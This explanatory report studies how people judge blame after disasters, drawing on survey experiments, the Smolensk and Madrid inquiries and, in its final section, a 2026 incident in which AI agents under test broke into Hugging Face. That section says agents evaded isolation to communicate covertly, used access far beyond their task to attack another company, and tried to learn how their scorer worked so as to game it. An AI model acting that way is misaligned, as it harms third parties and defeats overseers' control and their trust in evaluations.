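Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 60% chance that Russia carried out an attack, and a Republican thinks there is a 20% chance. An expert then blames Russia, and both consider this accusation three times as likely if Russia is guilty as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the Democrat's estimate should rise to 82% and the Republican's to 43%. They are still 39 points apart, even though they gave the expert the same weight and neither misstated their beliefs to support their party. If a second expert, whom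 they trusted as much as the first, investigated independently and reached the same conclusion, their estimates would rise to 93% and 69%.

### Paying people for correct answers

Researchers can detect expressive responding more directly by asking everyone the same factual questions and paying a randomly chosen half of them a small amount for each correct answer. The payment gives people a reason to stop giving answers they don't believe. Suppose the partisan gap is 30 points without payment and 12 points with it. Researchers would attribute the 18-point reduction, or 60% of the original gap, to expressive responding.

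John Bullock and colleagues published two experiments in 2015 that paid some participants for correct answers to questions on which the parties usually disagree, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. The payments reduced the partisan gap in answers by about 55% in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Some participants in the second could also earn a smaller amount by saying they didn't know, and the gap among them shrank by about 80%.

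The payment for "don't know" has a large effect because many people who pick their party's preferred answer don't know the right one. If a correct answer earns a dollar, someone who can't choose between two answers expects to earn 50 cents from either, so she loses nothing by picking the one that makes her party look good. If "don't know" pays 60 cents, picking that answer costs her 10 cents. The experiment therefore suggests that much of the original gap came from people who were unsure, and relatively little from people with firm but opposite beliefs.

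Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported similar results the same year, from two nationally representative surveys about economic conditions. Payments reduced the partisan gap, and so did an on-screen message asking people to answer accurately. Many people seem to treat a question about the economy as a question about their opinion of the president unless told otherwise.

The main objection is that paid participants may give the answer they think is expected instead of the one they believe. Someone who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still report the official figure and collect the dollar. The gap would then shrink even though people's beliefs were no closer. The appeal for accuracy partly answers this objection because it offered no money, but a cooperative participant might still have taken it as a request for the official figure.

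The objection is stronger when the cause of an event is disputed. Researchers can mark answers about unemployment against published figures, but nobody could mark answers about where COVID-19 began. If researchers paid people to name Russia as the SolarWinds hacker, they would learn only who knew the US government's position. This would still be worth knowing after the blackout, because some apparent doubters may not have heard what the investigators concluded, while others may have heard it and rejected it. Payment could distinguish these two groups, though it could not show what the second group really believed.

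### How certain the accuser sounds

Governments usually qualify their accusations. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people are more willing to act on an accusation that sounds certain.

In an experiment published in 2017, two researchers at Cornell University recruited 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Participants read that officials in the CIA and FBI blamed Russia for a cyberattack. The researchers varied four parts of the story:

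- The attack either drained money from bank accounts or made nuclear power plants melt down, which killed people.
- It harmed either hundreds of Americans or thousands.
- Russia was either "probably" or "almost certainly" involved.
- The officials' assessment either had bipartisan support or did not.

The researchers then measured support for four responses: gathering more information, imposing economic sanctions, launching a similar cyberattack, and carrying out airstrikes.

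The meltdown raised support for airstrikes by about 32 percentage points compared with the bank theft, but it had no effect on support for sanctions or a cyberattack. The researchers attributed the increase to the deaths. But the two stories differed in other ways, and radioactive contamination might alarm people even if nobody died. Bipartisan agreement with the assessment raised support for each of the three kinds of retaliation by about 6 points. This effect came from one short statement in a story, whereas real politicians who agreed about a culprit would repeat the point for weeks.

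The choice between "probably" and "almost certainly" made no noticeable difference. The researchers suggested that people may not distinguish between the two phrases, or that the information about party support may have outweighed the difference in wording.

Democrats in this experiment were far more hostile to Russia than Republicans were, but they were no more supportive of force. Airstrikes had the support of 33% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, a difference that could be due to chance. Democrats were somewhat more supportive of sanctions, at 90% to 81%. Some participants said they worried about escalation with a nuclear power, which may have restrained people in both parties. Opposition to airstrikes is therefore a poor measure of doubt that Russia was guilty, because someone could be certain of its guilt and still not want to bomb it.

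Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, found that certainty mattered. They asked 2,025 US respondents to make repeated choices between scenarios. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, a typical question paired an attack that intelligence sources were 70% certain had come from China with one that they were 40% certain had come from the United Kingdom. The scenarios also varied the proposed form of retaliation and the risk that the conflict would escalate. People's choices across many pairs show how much weight they give to each feature, including features they might not mention if asked for their reasons.

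Lower certainty reduced support for retaliation. The researchers estimated that authorities had to be about 60% certain to win public support for a response, but this threshold depended on who the suspect was. Doubt reduced support for retaliation more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. At 50% certainty, for example, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

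The two experiments probably produced different results on certainty because they presented it differently. A person who sees 70% beside 40% will easily notice the difference, while someone who reads only "probably" has nothing to compare it with. Real announcements are more like the Cornell version. When the CIA said with low confidence that COVID-19 had most likely come from a laboratory, few people had a second, more confident assessment to compare it with. The 60% threshold may therefore describe how people weigh uncertainty when it is pointed out to them, and they may weigh it much less when reading the news.

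The effect of the suspect's identity fits Marcus Schulzke's argument, in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, that people who lack facts blame familiar enemies. This can be sensible, because a country that has hacked its rivals before is a more likely suspect than one that hasn't, and people who start with that belief need less new evidence. But it also makes a false flag easier, because people are already inclined to blame the familiar enemy that the attacker imitates.

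People who suspect a familiar enemy can also overlook an accident. Ryan Shandler, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech about a computer problem at a Florida water plant that news reports had described as a major cyberattack but that an employee had caused by mistake. The same error would be easy to make about the imagined blackout, since a burst of valid commands could look like sabotage to anyone who expected it.

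### Anger and the first suspect

Costantino Pischedda, Andrew Cheon and Sara Moller studied why, when nobody claims responsibility for an attack, the victims are often sure who did it while outsiders remain doubtful. In 2019, for example, the US government blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, but its allies Japan and Germany thought the available evidence was insufficient. Secret intelligence could explain such differences, but the researchers suspected that anger also contributed. Earlier psychological studies had found that angry people feel more certain, want somebody to blame, and pay less attention to evidence that points elsewhere.

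Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, tested this on 402 adults living in the United States, recruited to match census figures for gender, age and education. Participants read about a terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties and saw a photograph of a wrecked building. The researchers chose terrorism over a cyberattack partly because they expected it to make people angrier. Intelligence and media reports pointed to the Sons of Freedom, an invented group that wanted foreign troops out of its homeland. The researchers varied whether the attack had hit the participants' own country or a foreign one, and whether the group had claimed responsibility.

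When the group had not claimed the attack, 51% of people who read about an attack on their own country were at least somewhat confident that the group was guilty, compared with 34% of those who read about an attack on a foreign country. When the group had claimed the attack, there was no significant difference. About 100 people read each version, so the true effect for an unclaimed attack could be as small as 4 percentage points or as large as 30.

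At the end, participants chose the word that best described how they felt.

| Feeling | Own country attacked | Foreign country attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 33% | 20% |
| Fear | 24% | 13% |
| Confusion | 12% | 27% |
| Indifference | 18% | 21% |
| Resignation | 8% | 11% |
| Other | 5% | 8% |

A statistical analysis indicated that anger accounted for part of the difference in confidence. But participants described their feelings only after naming a culprit, which may itself have made them angry, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Pischedda and colleagues had a good reason for this order, since asking people to label an emotion can weaken its effect on their judgment. The difference in confidence between the two groups is more certain, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

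The story had supplied the angry participants with a suspect. The danger after a disaster is therefore that people become certain about the first plausible culprit they hear of. If an official suggested on the first morning of the blackout that a foreign state was responsible, angry residents could become confident of it well before engineers had read the logs. Pischedda and colleagues also warn that anger can make people too quick to dismiss the possibility of an accident. In an accident, nobody meant to hurt them, although they can still be furious with a negligent company.

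Anger after a real disaster would be stronger and last longer than the anger a short story can produce. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, anger was the emotion Americans most commonly reported, both at the time and a year later. If mild anger accounted for even part of the 17-point difference in confidence, anger might well have a larger effect after a disaster that killed several hundred people. But people would also have much more time to hear new evidence than they did in the experiment, which stopped after a single story.

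### When the attack helps one party

Foreign interference in an election usually helps one side, whereas the bank thefts and meltdowns in the Cornell experiment hurt Americans of both parties. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2020) ran experiments on how Americans would react to such interference. People condemned it more, and were more eager to retaliate, when the foreign country sided with the opposing party than when it helped their own. But they generally rejected a military response even when their own party was the victim. *Frames of the Intervention in the 2016 US Presidential Election* (Tentchoff, 2020) describes the overall result as broad disapproval of intrusive interference, with party affecting how strong the disapproval was.

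The participants were reacting to interference that the researchers had described to them, so the results don't show whether they would have accepted the accusation. The results do support the idea that the hack of the Democratic National Committee became partisan because of whom it helped. A voter who minds interference less when it benefits her party also has a motive to doubt that it happened.

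Tentchoff tried to change opinion about a real case, the Russian interference of 2016. He read opinion pieces from outlets including the *New York Times*, the *National Review* and Fox News, and found four common accounts. They differed on whether the problem was the interference or the suspicion of Trump that followed, and on whether Russia or Americans were mainly to blame. He then gave survey participants short opinion pieces based on these accounts and asked about their stance toward Russia. He expected the pieces that blamed Russia to make people more willing to act against it, especially when the argument suited their party.

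None of the pieces had a detectable effect. This was a master's project, and Tentchoff found the result difficult to interpret. The pieces may have been too weak, or Americans may have already heard so much about 2016 that a few more paragraphs could not sway them. If the second explanation is right, experiments with invented attacks may exaggerate how easily people would change their minds during a long public argument. They may be a better guide to the first days after a disaster, when most people have not yet taken a position.

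### How far the findings fit together

These experiments conflict less than they appear to, because believing an accusation is different from supporting retaliation. Leal and Musgrave varied who endorsed the accusation and found that the two parties responded alike. Jardine and colleagues varied the accused country and found that this mattered more to Republicans. A Republican and a Democrat may believe an independent expert equally and still differ in how much the expert's conclusion makes them want to punish China.

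The parties also seem to differ more when an answer has political consequences. Democrats were cautious when their answer might endorse a proposal from Trump, and people in both parties were more tolerant of interference that helped their side. Democrats and Republicans were more alike when they judged an expert's claim or an attack that hurt everyone. People might therefore judge a finding about the cause of the blackout more fairly if officials published it separately from any plan to respond, although journalists would ask about the response within minutes.

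A hypothetical scenario also leaves out most of what makes real attributions hard to accept. Researchers decide what the evidence is and who counts as independent, and participants have little reason to suspect the story. They usually hear one account once and answer immediately. After a real attack, they would hear rival accounts from politicians, companies and friends, perhaps for years. Repeated denials from a party leader could undo much of the effect of an expert's endorsement, but none of these experiments tested this. Some researchers have surveyed people just after a real ransomware attack, but they could not choose the culprit or randomly assign people to be victims.

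The scenarios also concern foreign states or terrorists, so they provide little evidence on whether people would accept that nobody had intended the harm in the blackout. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have offered an AI system as a possible culprit. Research on Russia and China can't show how people would judge an AI agent, because people judge those countries partly by what they have done before and what they seem to want, and many people have no comparable picture of an AI agent. They might find it an unconvincing suspect, or they might accept it quickly because films have made the idea familiar.

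Researchers could test this with the blackout story. They could tell every participant that commands had opened the breakers, then vary whether investigators blamed the operator's AI agent, a criminal gang, a foreign state or a faulty update. They could separately vary whether the finding came from an intelligence agency, independent engineers or the AI's developer, and whether a party leader rejected it. To avoid confusing disbelief with reluctance to retaliate, they would need to ask about the cause before blame or punishment. They could question the same people again a month later, after giving them a competing explanation, to see whether their answers had changed.

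## Smolensk and Madrid: official inquiries that did not end the dispute

People can argue about a real disaster for decades, much longer than the few minutes a survey experiment lasts. An air crash killed Poland's president in 2010, and bombs on commuter trains killed 192 people in Madrid in 2004. In both countries official bodies investigated at length and reached clear conclusions. In Poland most supporters of one party still thought the president might have died in an attack, and a later government set up its own inquiry to replace the first. In Spain the government first named the wrong culprit, and some politicians and journalists still promoted that explanation after a court convicted other people.

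### The crash and the two reports

On April 10, 2010, a Polish air force Tu-154M was taking President Lech Kaczyński, his wife and many senior officials to a ceremony in Russia marking 70 years since the Katyn massacre, in which the Soviet secret police shot thousands of Polish officers. The plane came in to land at Smolensk in thick fog, hit trees and crashed, killing all 96 people on board.

Kaczyński came from Law and Justice (PiS), a national-conservative party led by his twin brother, Jarosław. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, whose government was in charge of investigating the president's death, belonged to PiS's main rival, the centrist Civic Platform (PO).

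The Interstate Aviation Committee, which ran Russia's investigation, reported in January 2011. According to 24kurier.pl's *16 lat od katastrofy smoleńskiej*, the committee concluded that the plane was in working order and that the crew tried to land despite repeated warnings that conditions were unsafe. The committee also suggested that the commander of the Polish air force, who was in the cockpit, had pressured the pilots. That suggestion caused outrage in Poland.

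A Polish commission led by Interior Minister Jerzy Miller reported in July 2011. It agreed with the Russian report that the crash was an accident, in which the plane descended below the minimum safe height and broke up after hitting trees. It found no evidence of an explosion in the voice or flight data recordings. But it put part of the blame on the Russian air traffic controllers, whose mistakes the Russian report had left out.

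### Russia's control of the evidence

The plane had crashed in Russia, so Russia held the wreck, the original flight recorders and the recordings from the control tower. Under a memorandum described in naTemat's *Śledztwo ws. zdrady umorzone. Sikorski nie oszczędził "kłamców smoleńskich"* (2026), Russia promised Poland prompt copies of the flight recordings but could keep the originals until its own investigation ended. By the fall of 2010, a senior Polish investigator was complaining that Russia had not sent documents he had requested.

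In May 2012 the polling foundation CBOS asked 1,017 Polish adults whether the Russians were hiding evidence and covering up mistakes by the controllers and airfield staff. *Katastrofa pod Smoleńskiem* (2012) reports that 68% said yes, including 91% of PiS voters and 61% of PO voters. Yet only 5% of PO voters thought the president might have died in an attack, compared with 60% of PiS voters. Most PO voters evidently suspected a cover-up of incompetence. This was reasonable, because Russian officials had a motive to hide their controllers' careless work whether or not anybody had attacked the plane.

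The way Tusk's government had cooperated with Russia was also disputed. It had agreed to investigate under an annex to the international convention on civil aviation. Tusk's opponents, including the PiS politician Antoni Macierewicz, accused him and other officials of knowingly choosing terms that deprived Poland of influence over the investigation. Prosecutors opened a case of "diplomatic treason" in August 2016, when PiS was in power, and questioned 488 witnesses. They dropped it ten years later, when Tusk was prime minister again. According to Polsat News' *Śledztwo ws. katastrofy smoleńskiej. Prokuratura ogłasza finał głośnej sprawy* (2026), they concluded that the annex had given Polish representatives access to the site and the wreck almost immediately, and that no alternative would have protected Poland's interests better.

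### How Poles received the Miller report

In February 2011, 75% of Poles called the Russian report unreliable, while 48% expected the Polish one to be reliable. CBOS's *Polacy o raporcie Komisji Millera i przyczynach katastrofy prezydenckiego samolotu pod Smoleńskiem* (2011) found that in August, after the Polish report came out, 30% considered it reliable and 41% unreliable. Among PO voters, 61% called it reliable, compared with 15% of PiS voters.

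People had some reason to doubt the commission. Miller was a minister in the government whose handling of the flight was in question. His report was also long and technical, and 46% of university graduates called it reliable, compared with 17% of people with only a primary education. But the report exposed serious failings in the air force unit that flew the president, and the defense minister resigned when it came out. A commission that only wanted to protect the government would probably have criticized the defense ministry less.

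People who rejected the report did not necessarily have another explanation. Macierewicz, who led a group of MPs investigating the crash, claimed at the time that the plane had lost all power just above the ground. Only 12% of Poles believed him, 51% did not, and the rest had no opinion. Majorities of both parties' voters held Poland and Russia equally responsible for the crash.

PO and PiS voters differed more over which mistakes mattered. CBOS listed the causes named in the Miller report and let people choose up to four. PO voters were more likely to choose pressure on the pilots to land (43%, compared with 17% of PiS voters). Among PiS voters, 68% chose wrong information from the Russian control tower, compared with 40% of PO voters. Someone could accept that the crash was an accident and still pick the causes that spared their own side, much as Bisgaard's participants did with the economy.

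### The explosion theory

Macierewicz's group later argued that explosions had destroyed the plane. According to Euronews (2018), Jarosław Kaczyński claimed that PO politicians had helped falsify the reports to hide Russia's part in the assassination of his brother, who had supported Georgia in its 2008 war with Russia.

PiS gained from keeping public attention on the crash. Its supporters met every month to mourn the victims and protest. *Die Smolensker Monatsfeier als Ritual und populistisches Mobilisierungsinstrument* (Wejwoda, 2026) describes these gatherings as a way for the party to mobilize people, although they began among conservative civic groups. PO had an interest in the finding that the crash was an accident, since the alternative was that it had covered up a murder. But it had little desire for close scrutiny of how its own ministries had organized the flight. The historian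 Antoni Dudek told Radio Kraków that neither camp had an interest in an independent, critical examination.

In the fall of 2012 the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that investigators had found traces of explosives on the wreck. Prosecutors denied it. In CBOS's November survey, 26% of Poles thought the president might have died in an attack, the same as in October. But the share who rejected the idea had fallen from 62% to 56%, and the share who were unsure had risen by the same amount. The report seems to have weakened confidence in the official explanation without persuading more people that there had been an attack. Dziennik Związkowy's *Poles increasingly confused over Smolensk disaster* describes a 2013 TNS Polska poll in which 45% said they did not know what had caused the crash, 11 points more than in April of that year.

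Belief in an attack rose to 33% in February 2013 and fell back to 28% by October. In the weeks before the October survey, a government team began answering Macierewicz's claims at its own press conferences, and one of his experts admitted lying about a piece of evidence. These events may have contributed to the decline, but it was small and the polls cannot show what caused it.

### A second inquiry under a new government

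PiS won the 2015 election, and Macierewicz became defense minister. In 2016 he set up a subcommittee to investigate the crash again. The subcommittee proposed various causes, and in its final report in 2022 it blamed explosions on board and accused Russia of causing them. Poland now had two official explanations, one from each party's time in government.

As the subcommittee was starting work, CBOS's *Polacy o wyjaśnianiu katastrofy smoleńskiej w przeddzień jej szóstej rocznicy* found that 23% of Poles thought it would find different causes from those in the Miller report, and only 15% thought it would resolve the doubts. Four years later, CBOS's *10 rocznica katastrofy pod Smoleńskiem* (2020) found that 51% rated its work badly and 22% rated it well. Even on the political right, where 51% thought an attack was possible, only 37% approved of the subcommittee.

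The share of Poles who thought the causes had been fully explained rose steadily while the first inquiry's findings stood, from 13% in 2011 to 29% in 2016. By 2020, after four years of official reinvestigation, it had fallen to 23%, and 38% thought that practically nothing had been explained, the highest figure CBOS had recorded. The subcommittee had not yet published its final report, so the 2020 survey cannot measure the effect of its conclusions.

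Tusk returned to power in December 2023, and his new defense minister dissolved the subcommittee within days. After a review in 2024, the ministry accused the subcommittee of disregarding evidence against an explosion and referred dozens of suspected offenses to prosecutors. In December 2025 prosecutors charged Macierewicz with disclosing classified information while he led the subcommittee, which he denies (Super Express' *Smoleńsk*). A conviction would not show whether there had been an explosion, and his supporters could easily see the case as revenge.

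### Whether belief in an attack faded

CBOS asked Poles several times whether Lech Kaczyński "could have" died as the result of an attack. The October 2013 figures come from CBOS's *Opinie na temat przyczyn katastrofy pod Smoleńskiem. Czy konferencja naukowa rozstrzygnęłaby wątpliwości?* (2013). In 2020 CBOS broke the answers down by presidential candidate instead of party, so the last row compares people who planned to vote for Andrzej Duda, whom PiS supported, with those who planned to vote for Małgorzata Kidawa-Błońska of PO.

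| Survey | All adults: yes | All adults: no | PiS side: yes | PO side: yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 25% | 63% | 60% | 5% | 55 |
| October 2013 | 28% | 56% | 54% | 12% | 42 |
| March 2020 | 34% | 43% | 56% | 5% | 51 |

Ten years after the crash, more Poles accepted the possibility of an attack than in 2012, and far fewer rejected it. The gap between the two sides was about as wide as before. Each party's voters made up only part of the sample, so the apparent dip in 2013 may be chance. CBOS also urged caution about the 2020 figures, because the interviews began before Poland introduced emergency COVID-19 measures and the situation changed quickly during the interview period.

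Most people on the PiS side held this view, so it was not a fringe theory, but they held it less firmly than the totals suggest. In 2020, only 19% of Duda's voters answered "definitely yes", while 37% said "rather yes", 22% rejected the idea and 22% had no opinion. The question was about what could have happened, so someone who merely thought the matter unresolved might have said yes. Some voters outside the PiS side also accepted the idea, including 32% of those planning to vote for Szymon Hołownia, an independent.

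### The international experts

On November 27, 2026, Polish prosecutors published the conclusions of 22 specialists from several countries, including people who had worked on the Lockerbie bombing and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The team ruled out an explosion and a technical failure. Rzeczpospolita's *„Samolot nie powinien zejść niżej”. Biegli wskazali przyczynę katastrofy smoleńskiej* (2026) reported that they blamed a chain of events in which the crew misjudged the plane's height, flew an unstable approach and decided too late to abandon the landing. The specialists also criticized the Russian controllers and the Polish air force unit.

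For somebody who distrusts Tusk, the experts' conclusion is much better evidence than the Miller report. Prosecutors appointed the team in 2019, under a PiS government, and OKO.press' *Prokuratura obala kłamstwo smoleńskie Macierewicza* (2026) pointed out that the justice minister at the time was Zbigniew Ziobro, a close ally of the party. Any bias in the appointment would have favored PiS, whose theory the experts rejected.

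But the report became public under Tusk, seven years after the experts were appointed. The experts submitted a first version in August 2024, but prosecutors judged it incomplete and unclear. The prosecutors sent back 66 questions and received a supplement in May 2026, according to Vesti.bg's *Нов доклад за катастрофата в Смоленск*. Careful prosecutors would want such answers, but a suspicious person could think the delay allowed time to change the result.

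PiS rejected the conclusions. Macierewicz replied that none of the experts had been to Smolensk, and wPolityce.pl's *Macierewicz zdemaskował biegłych! "Żaden z nich nie był w Smoleńsku"* (2026) presented this as exposing them. He had a point, since the experts had no direct access to the wreck or the crash site and relied on evidence others had collected. But they could analyze the flight data anywhere, and Russia's control of the wreck hinders every investigator, including any who want to prove an explosion. Polls are needed to show whether PiS voters find the experts more convincing than their leaders do.

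### Madrid: three days before an election

On the morning of March 11, 2004, three days before Spain's general election, ten bombs exploded on four commuter trains in Madrid, killing 192 people and injuring about 2,000. According to Agenda Pública, political leaders blamed ETA, an armed group that had killed more than 800 people in its campaign for Basque independence. The only one who disagreed was Arnaldo Otegi, a Basque separatist whom few other Spaniards trusted on the subject. ETA was a sensible first guess because police had intercepted its explosives on the way to Madrid only weeks earlier.

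Ángel Acebes, the interior minister in José María Aznar's conservative People's Party (PP) government, said at midday that he had no doubt it was ETA, and Spain persuaded the UN Security Council to condemn the group by name the same day. Meanwhile, police had found a van containing detonators and a tape of Koran verses near the station where some of the bombers had boarded. Overnight they found a bomb that had failed to explode, and its phone card led them to Jamal Zougam, a Moroccan shopkeeper, whom they arrested on Saturday, March 13. The government announced the van and the arrests fairly quickly, but for much of that time it continued to call ETA the main suspect.

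The PP was known for its hard line against ETA, so an ETA attack would probably have helped it in Sunday's election. It had also supported the American invasion of Iraq against the wishes of most Spaniards, and an attack by jihadists would look like retaliation. On Saturday evening, crowds outside PP offices accused the government of lying. The Socialists, who had been behind in the polls, won the election by about 43% to 38%. Voters may have been punishing the PP for Iraq or for how it had handled the question of who was responsible for the attack, and the result alone doesn't show which.

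Unlike the Polish investigators, the Spanish police controlled their own evidence. The first strong clues against the jihadists came from officers who answered to a PP minister, at a time when his party badly needed the culprit to be ETA. That is a good reason to believe the clues and to doubt later claims that somebody planted them to help the Socialists.

### The 2007 judgment and the questions it left open

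On April 3, 2004, seven suspects blew themselves up when police surrounded their apartment outside Madrid. The surviving suspects and their suppliers went on trial in 2007. On October 31, Spain's National Court convicted 21 of the 28 defendants, including Zougam and a former miner who had supplied the explosives. It attributed the bombings to a jihadist cell and found no evidence that ETA had taken part. The Supreme Court overturned some of the convictions the following year but did not change that account.

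The National Court also acquitted a man whom prosecutors had accused of being a mastermind, and it did not identify anyone else who had ordered the attack. A criminal court has to decide whether the evidence proves the charges against each defendant, which it can do without explaining everything about the crime. People who favored the ETA theory suggested that ETA might have been the missing mastermind.

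For years, the newspaper *El Mundo* and presenters on the radio station COPE had suggested that somebody had planted the unexploded bomb, and that the bombers might have used a brand of dynamite associated with ETA. The judges concluded that all or most of the explosive came from the mine in northern Spain where the convicted miner had worked. Aznar had encouraged such doubts in 2004, when he told a parliamentary inquiry that the masterminds were not in distant deserts or mountains. His successor as PP leader, Mariano Rajoy, accepted the verdict but said he would support further investigation, which his supporters could take as permission to believe either account.

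A national newspaper and a popular radio program can keep a theory prominent even if fairly few people believe it, so the attention these claims received is a poor guide to how many PP voters believed them. It is not evidence of a majority like the one CBOS repeatedly found among PiS voters. People can also be hostile to ETA without believing that it bombed the trains. Ara's *The PP of 11-M remains obsessed with ETA* (2026) reported that Aznar marked the 22nd anniversary of the bombings by presenting a book by Jaime Mayor Oreja, a former interior minister. Mayor Oreja predicted in it that ETA, which has disbanded, would govern the Basque Country, which is a claim about politics today.

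When the PP returned to government in 2011, it did not set up an official body to prove ETA's guilt, so people who still blamed ETA had no government report to cite. PiS did set one up for the explosion theory four years later. The Spanish court had also identified perpetrators and traced their explosives, while the Polish commission asked people to accept that nobody had meant to kill their president. Either difference could help explain why the Polish dispute remained so much more partisan, but two cases are too few to say which mattered more.

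### Whether a better inquiry could have helped

In 2013 the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences proposed a scientific conference where specialists from both camps could test their explanations of the Smolensk crash against each other. The pollster CBOS found that 47% of Poles liked the idea and 30% opposed it. But 72% thought it would settle nothing, because it would not convince people who already believed their own version. Someone would also have had to decide which speakers met scientific standards, and CBOS's analyst expected the side whose speakers were rejected to call that decision biased.

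Of those who suspected an attack, 31% thought a conference could resolve the doubts and 79% wanted an international commission, compared with 10% and 24% of those who rejected the theory. Some who suspected an attack may have been open to persuasion by a body they considered independent. Others probably wanted a new inquiry because they expected it to prove them right, and would have rejected one that did not.

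The timing of an inquiry may matter as much as its quality. By the time the international team finished, Poles had lived with rival explanations for 16 years. To accept that the crash was an accident, PiS voters would have had to conclude that their leaders had misled them about a president's death. The same finding from an equally independent team in 2011 would have been easier for them to accept. After the imagined blackout, if one party appointed the inquiry, the next government could order a new one, as happened with Miller's. An inquiry would be harder to replace if both parties had approved its members before anyone knew the cause, though either party could still reject its findings.

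## The AI incidents of 2026 and how they were explained

Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Ten days after the attack began, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own AI agents had carried it out. The case resembles the imagined blackout more closely than Smolensk, Madrid or the earlier cyberattacks do, though the attack did far less harm. OpenAI's expert critics mostly accepted that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, but argued about whom to blame and whether "rogue" was a fair word.

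### From an unknown intruder to OpenAI

The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, according to a Hugging Face co-founder quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Hugging Face told the public three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describing an "autonomous AI agent system" whose operator it could not name.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the public had heard about the culprit |
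|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | An AI agent, operator unknown |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source | No change |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its finding | OpenAI's models, looking for the answers to a test |
| August 26 | OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published another | OpenAI's models, mainly trying to learn how the test was scored |

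OpenAI connected the two incidents partly by luck. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On July 16 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. By July 19 its staff were investigating a break-in on their own network and had linked it to a test of their models' hacking skills. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realized only then that the two incidents were the same.

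Two people told Reuters that OpenAI recognized its own agent earlier, on July 16, as soon as it read Hugging Face's post. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* repeated their account. Some employees may have suspected it then and confirmed it four days later. The date matters to anyone inclined to suspect a cover-up, because the earlier date means OpenAI kept quiet for five days instead of one.

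### Whom people suspected first

In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know whether the intruder had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety rules. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, with or without such rules. Both possibilities imply that a person chose to use an AI for the attack, which would make it human misuse, or a foreign attack if that person worked for a state.

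Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also seemed to think people were behind the attack. He told Fortune that the company had probably caught it before the "initiating humans" became involved. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported this on July 20, along with the company's finding that no human had started or directed the attack. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Delangue meant that somebody had launched the agent and left it to work. In an August interview with CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026), he said that a cyberattack makes people think of nation states and hacker groups, not "a company like OpenAI".

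It was sensible to suspect a criminal. Earlier that month the security company Sysdig had described what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, and someone still has to collect the ransom in such an attack. Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That pointed away from an ordinary thief, though a spy might have wanted the same datasets.

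Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, wrote afterward that Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. Hugging Face's disclosure did not mention any such suspicion, and Delangue's remarks suggest that the company suspected someone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role only in the week of the announcement.

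On July 17, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the public would notice the danger of open models when an agent "escaped from a Chinese lab", according to *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (Afonin, 2026). Ball was writing about the Chinese model Kimi K3, and there is no evidence that he knew about OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had never come forward, many Americans might have readily believed that the culprit was Chinese, for the same reason that participants in the cyberattack experiments were more willing to punish a rival than an ally.

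People also drew political lessons before anyone outside OpenAI knew the cause. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but the models' safety rules blocked the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, cited this as proof that limits on American models were a mistake. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, argued that defenders needed more of them. He made the same argument on CBS after OpenAI confessed. This was consistent, since his point about defense did not depend on who the attacker was, but it also suggests that learning the true cause of a disaster may not change the policies people recommend.

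### What the agents were after

OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of about 900 tasks that measure how well an AI can attack software. It wanted to know the most the models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally limit such work. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the solutions. The company wrote that "all evidence" suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

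The August investigation corrected part of this. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to conduct it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

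These agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of making contact, so they did not need to steal any. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they got their answers and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

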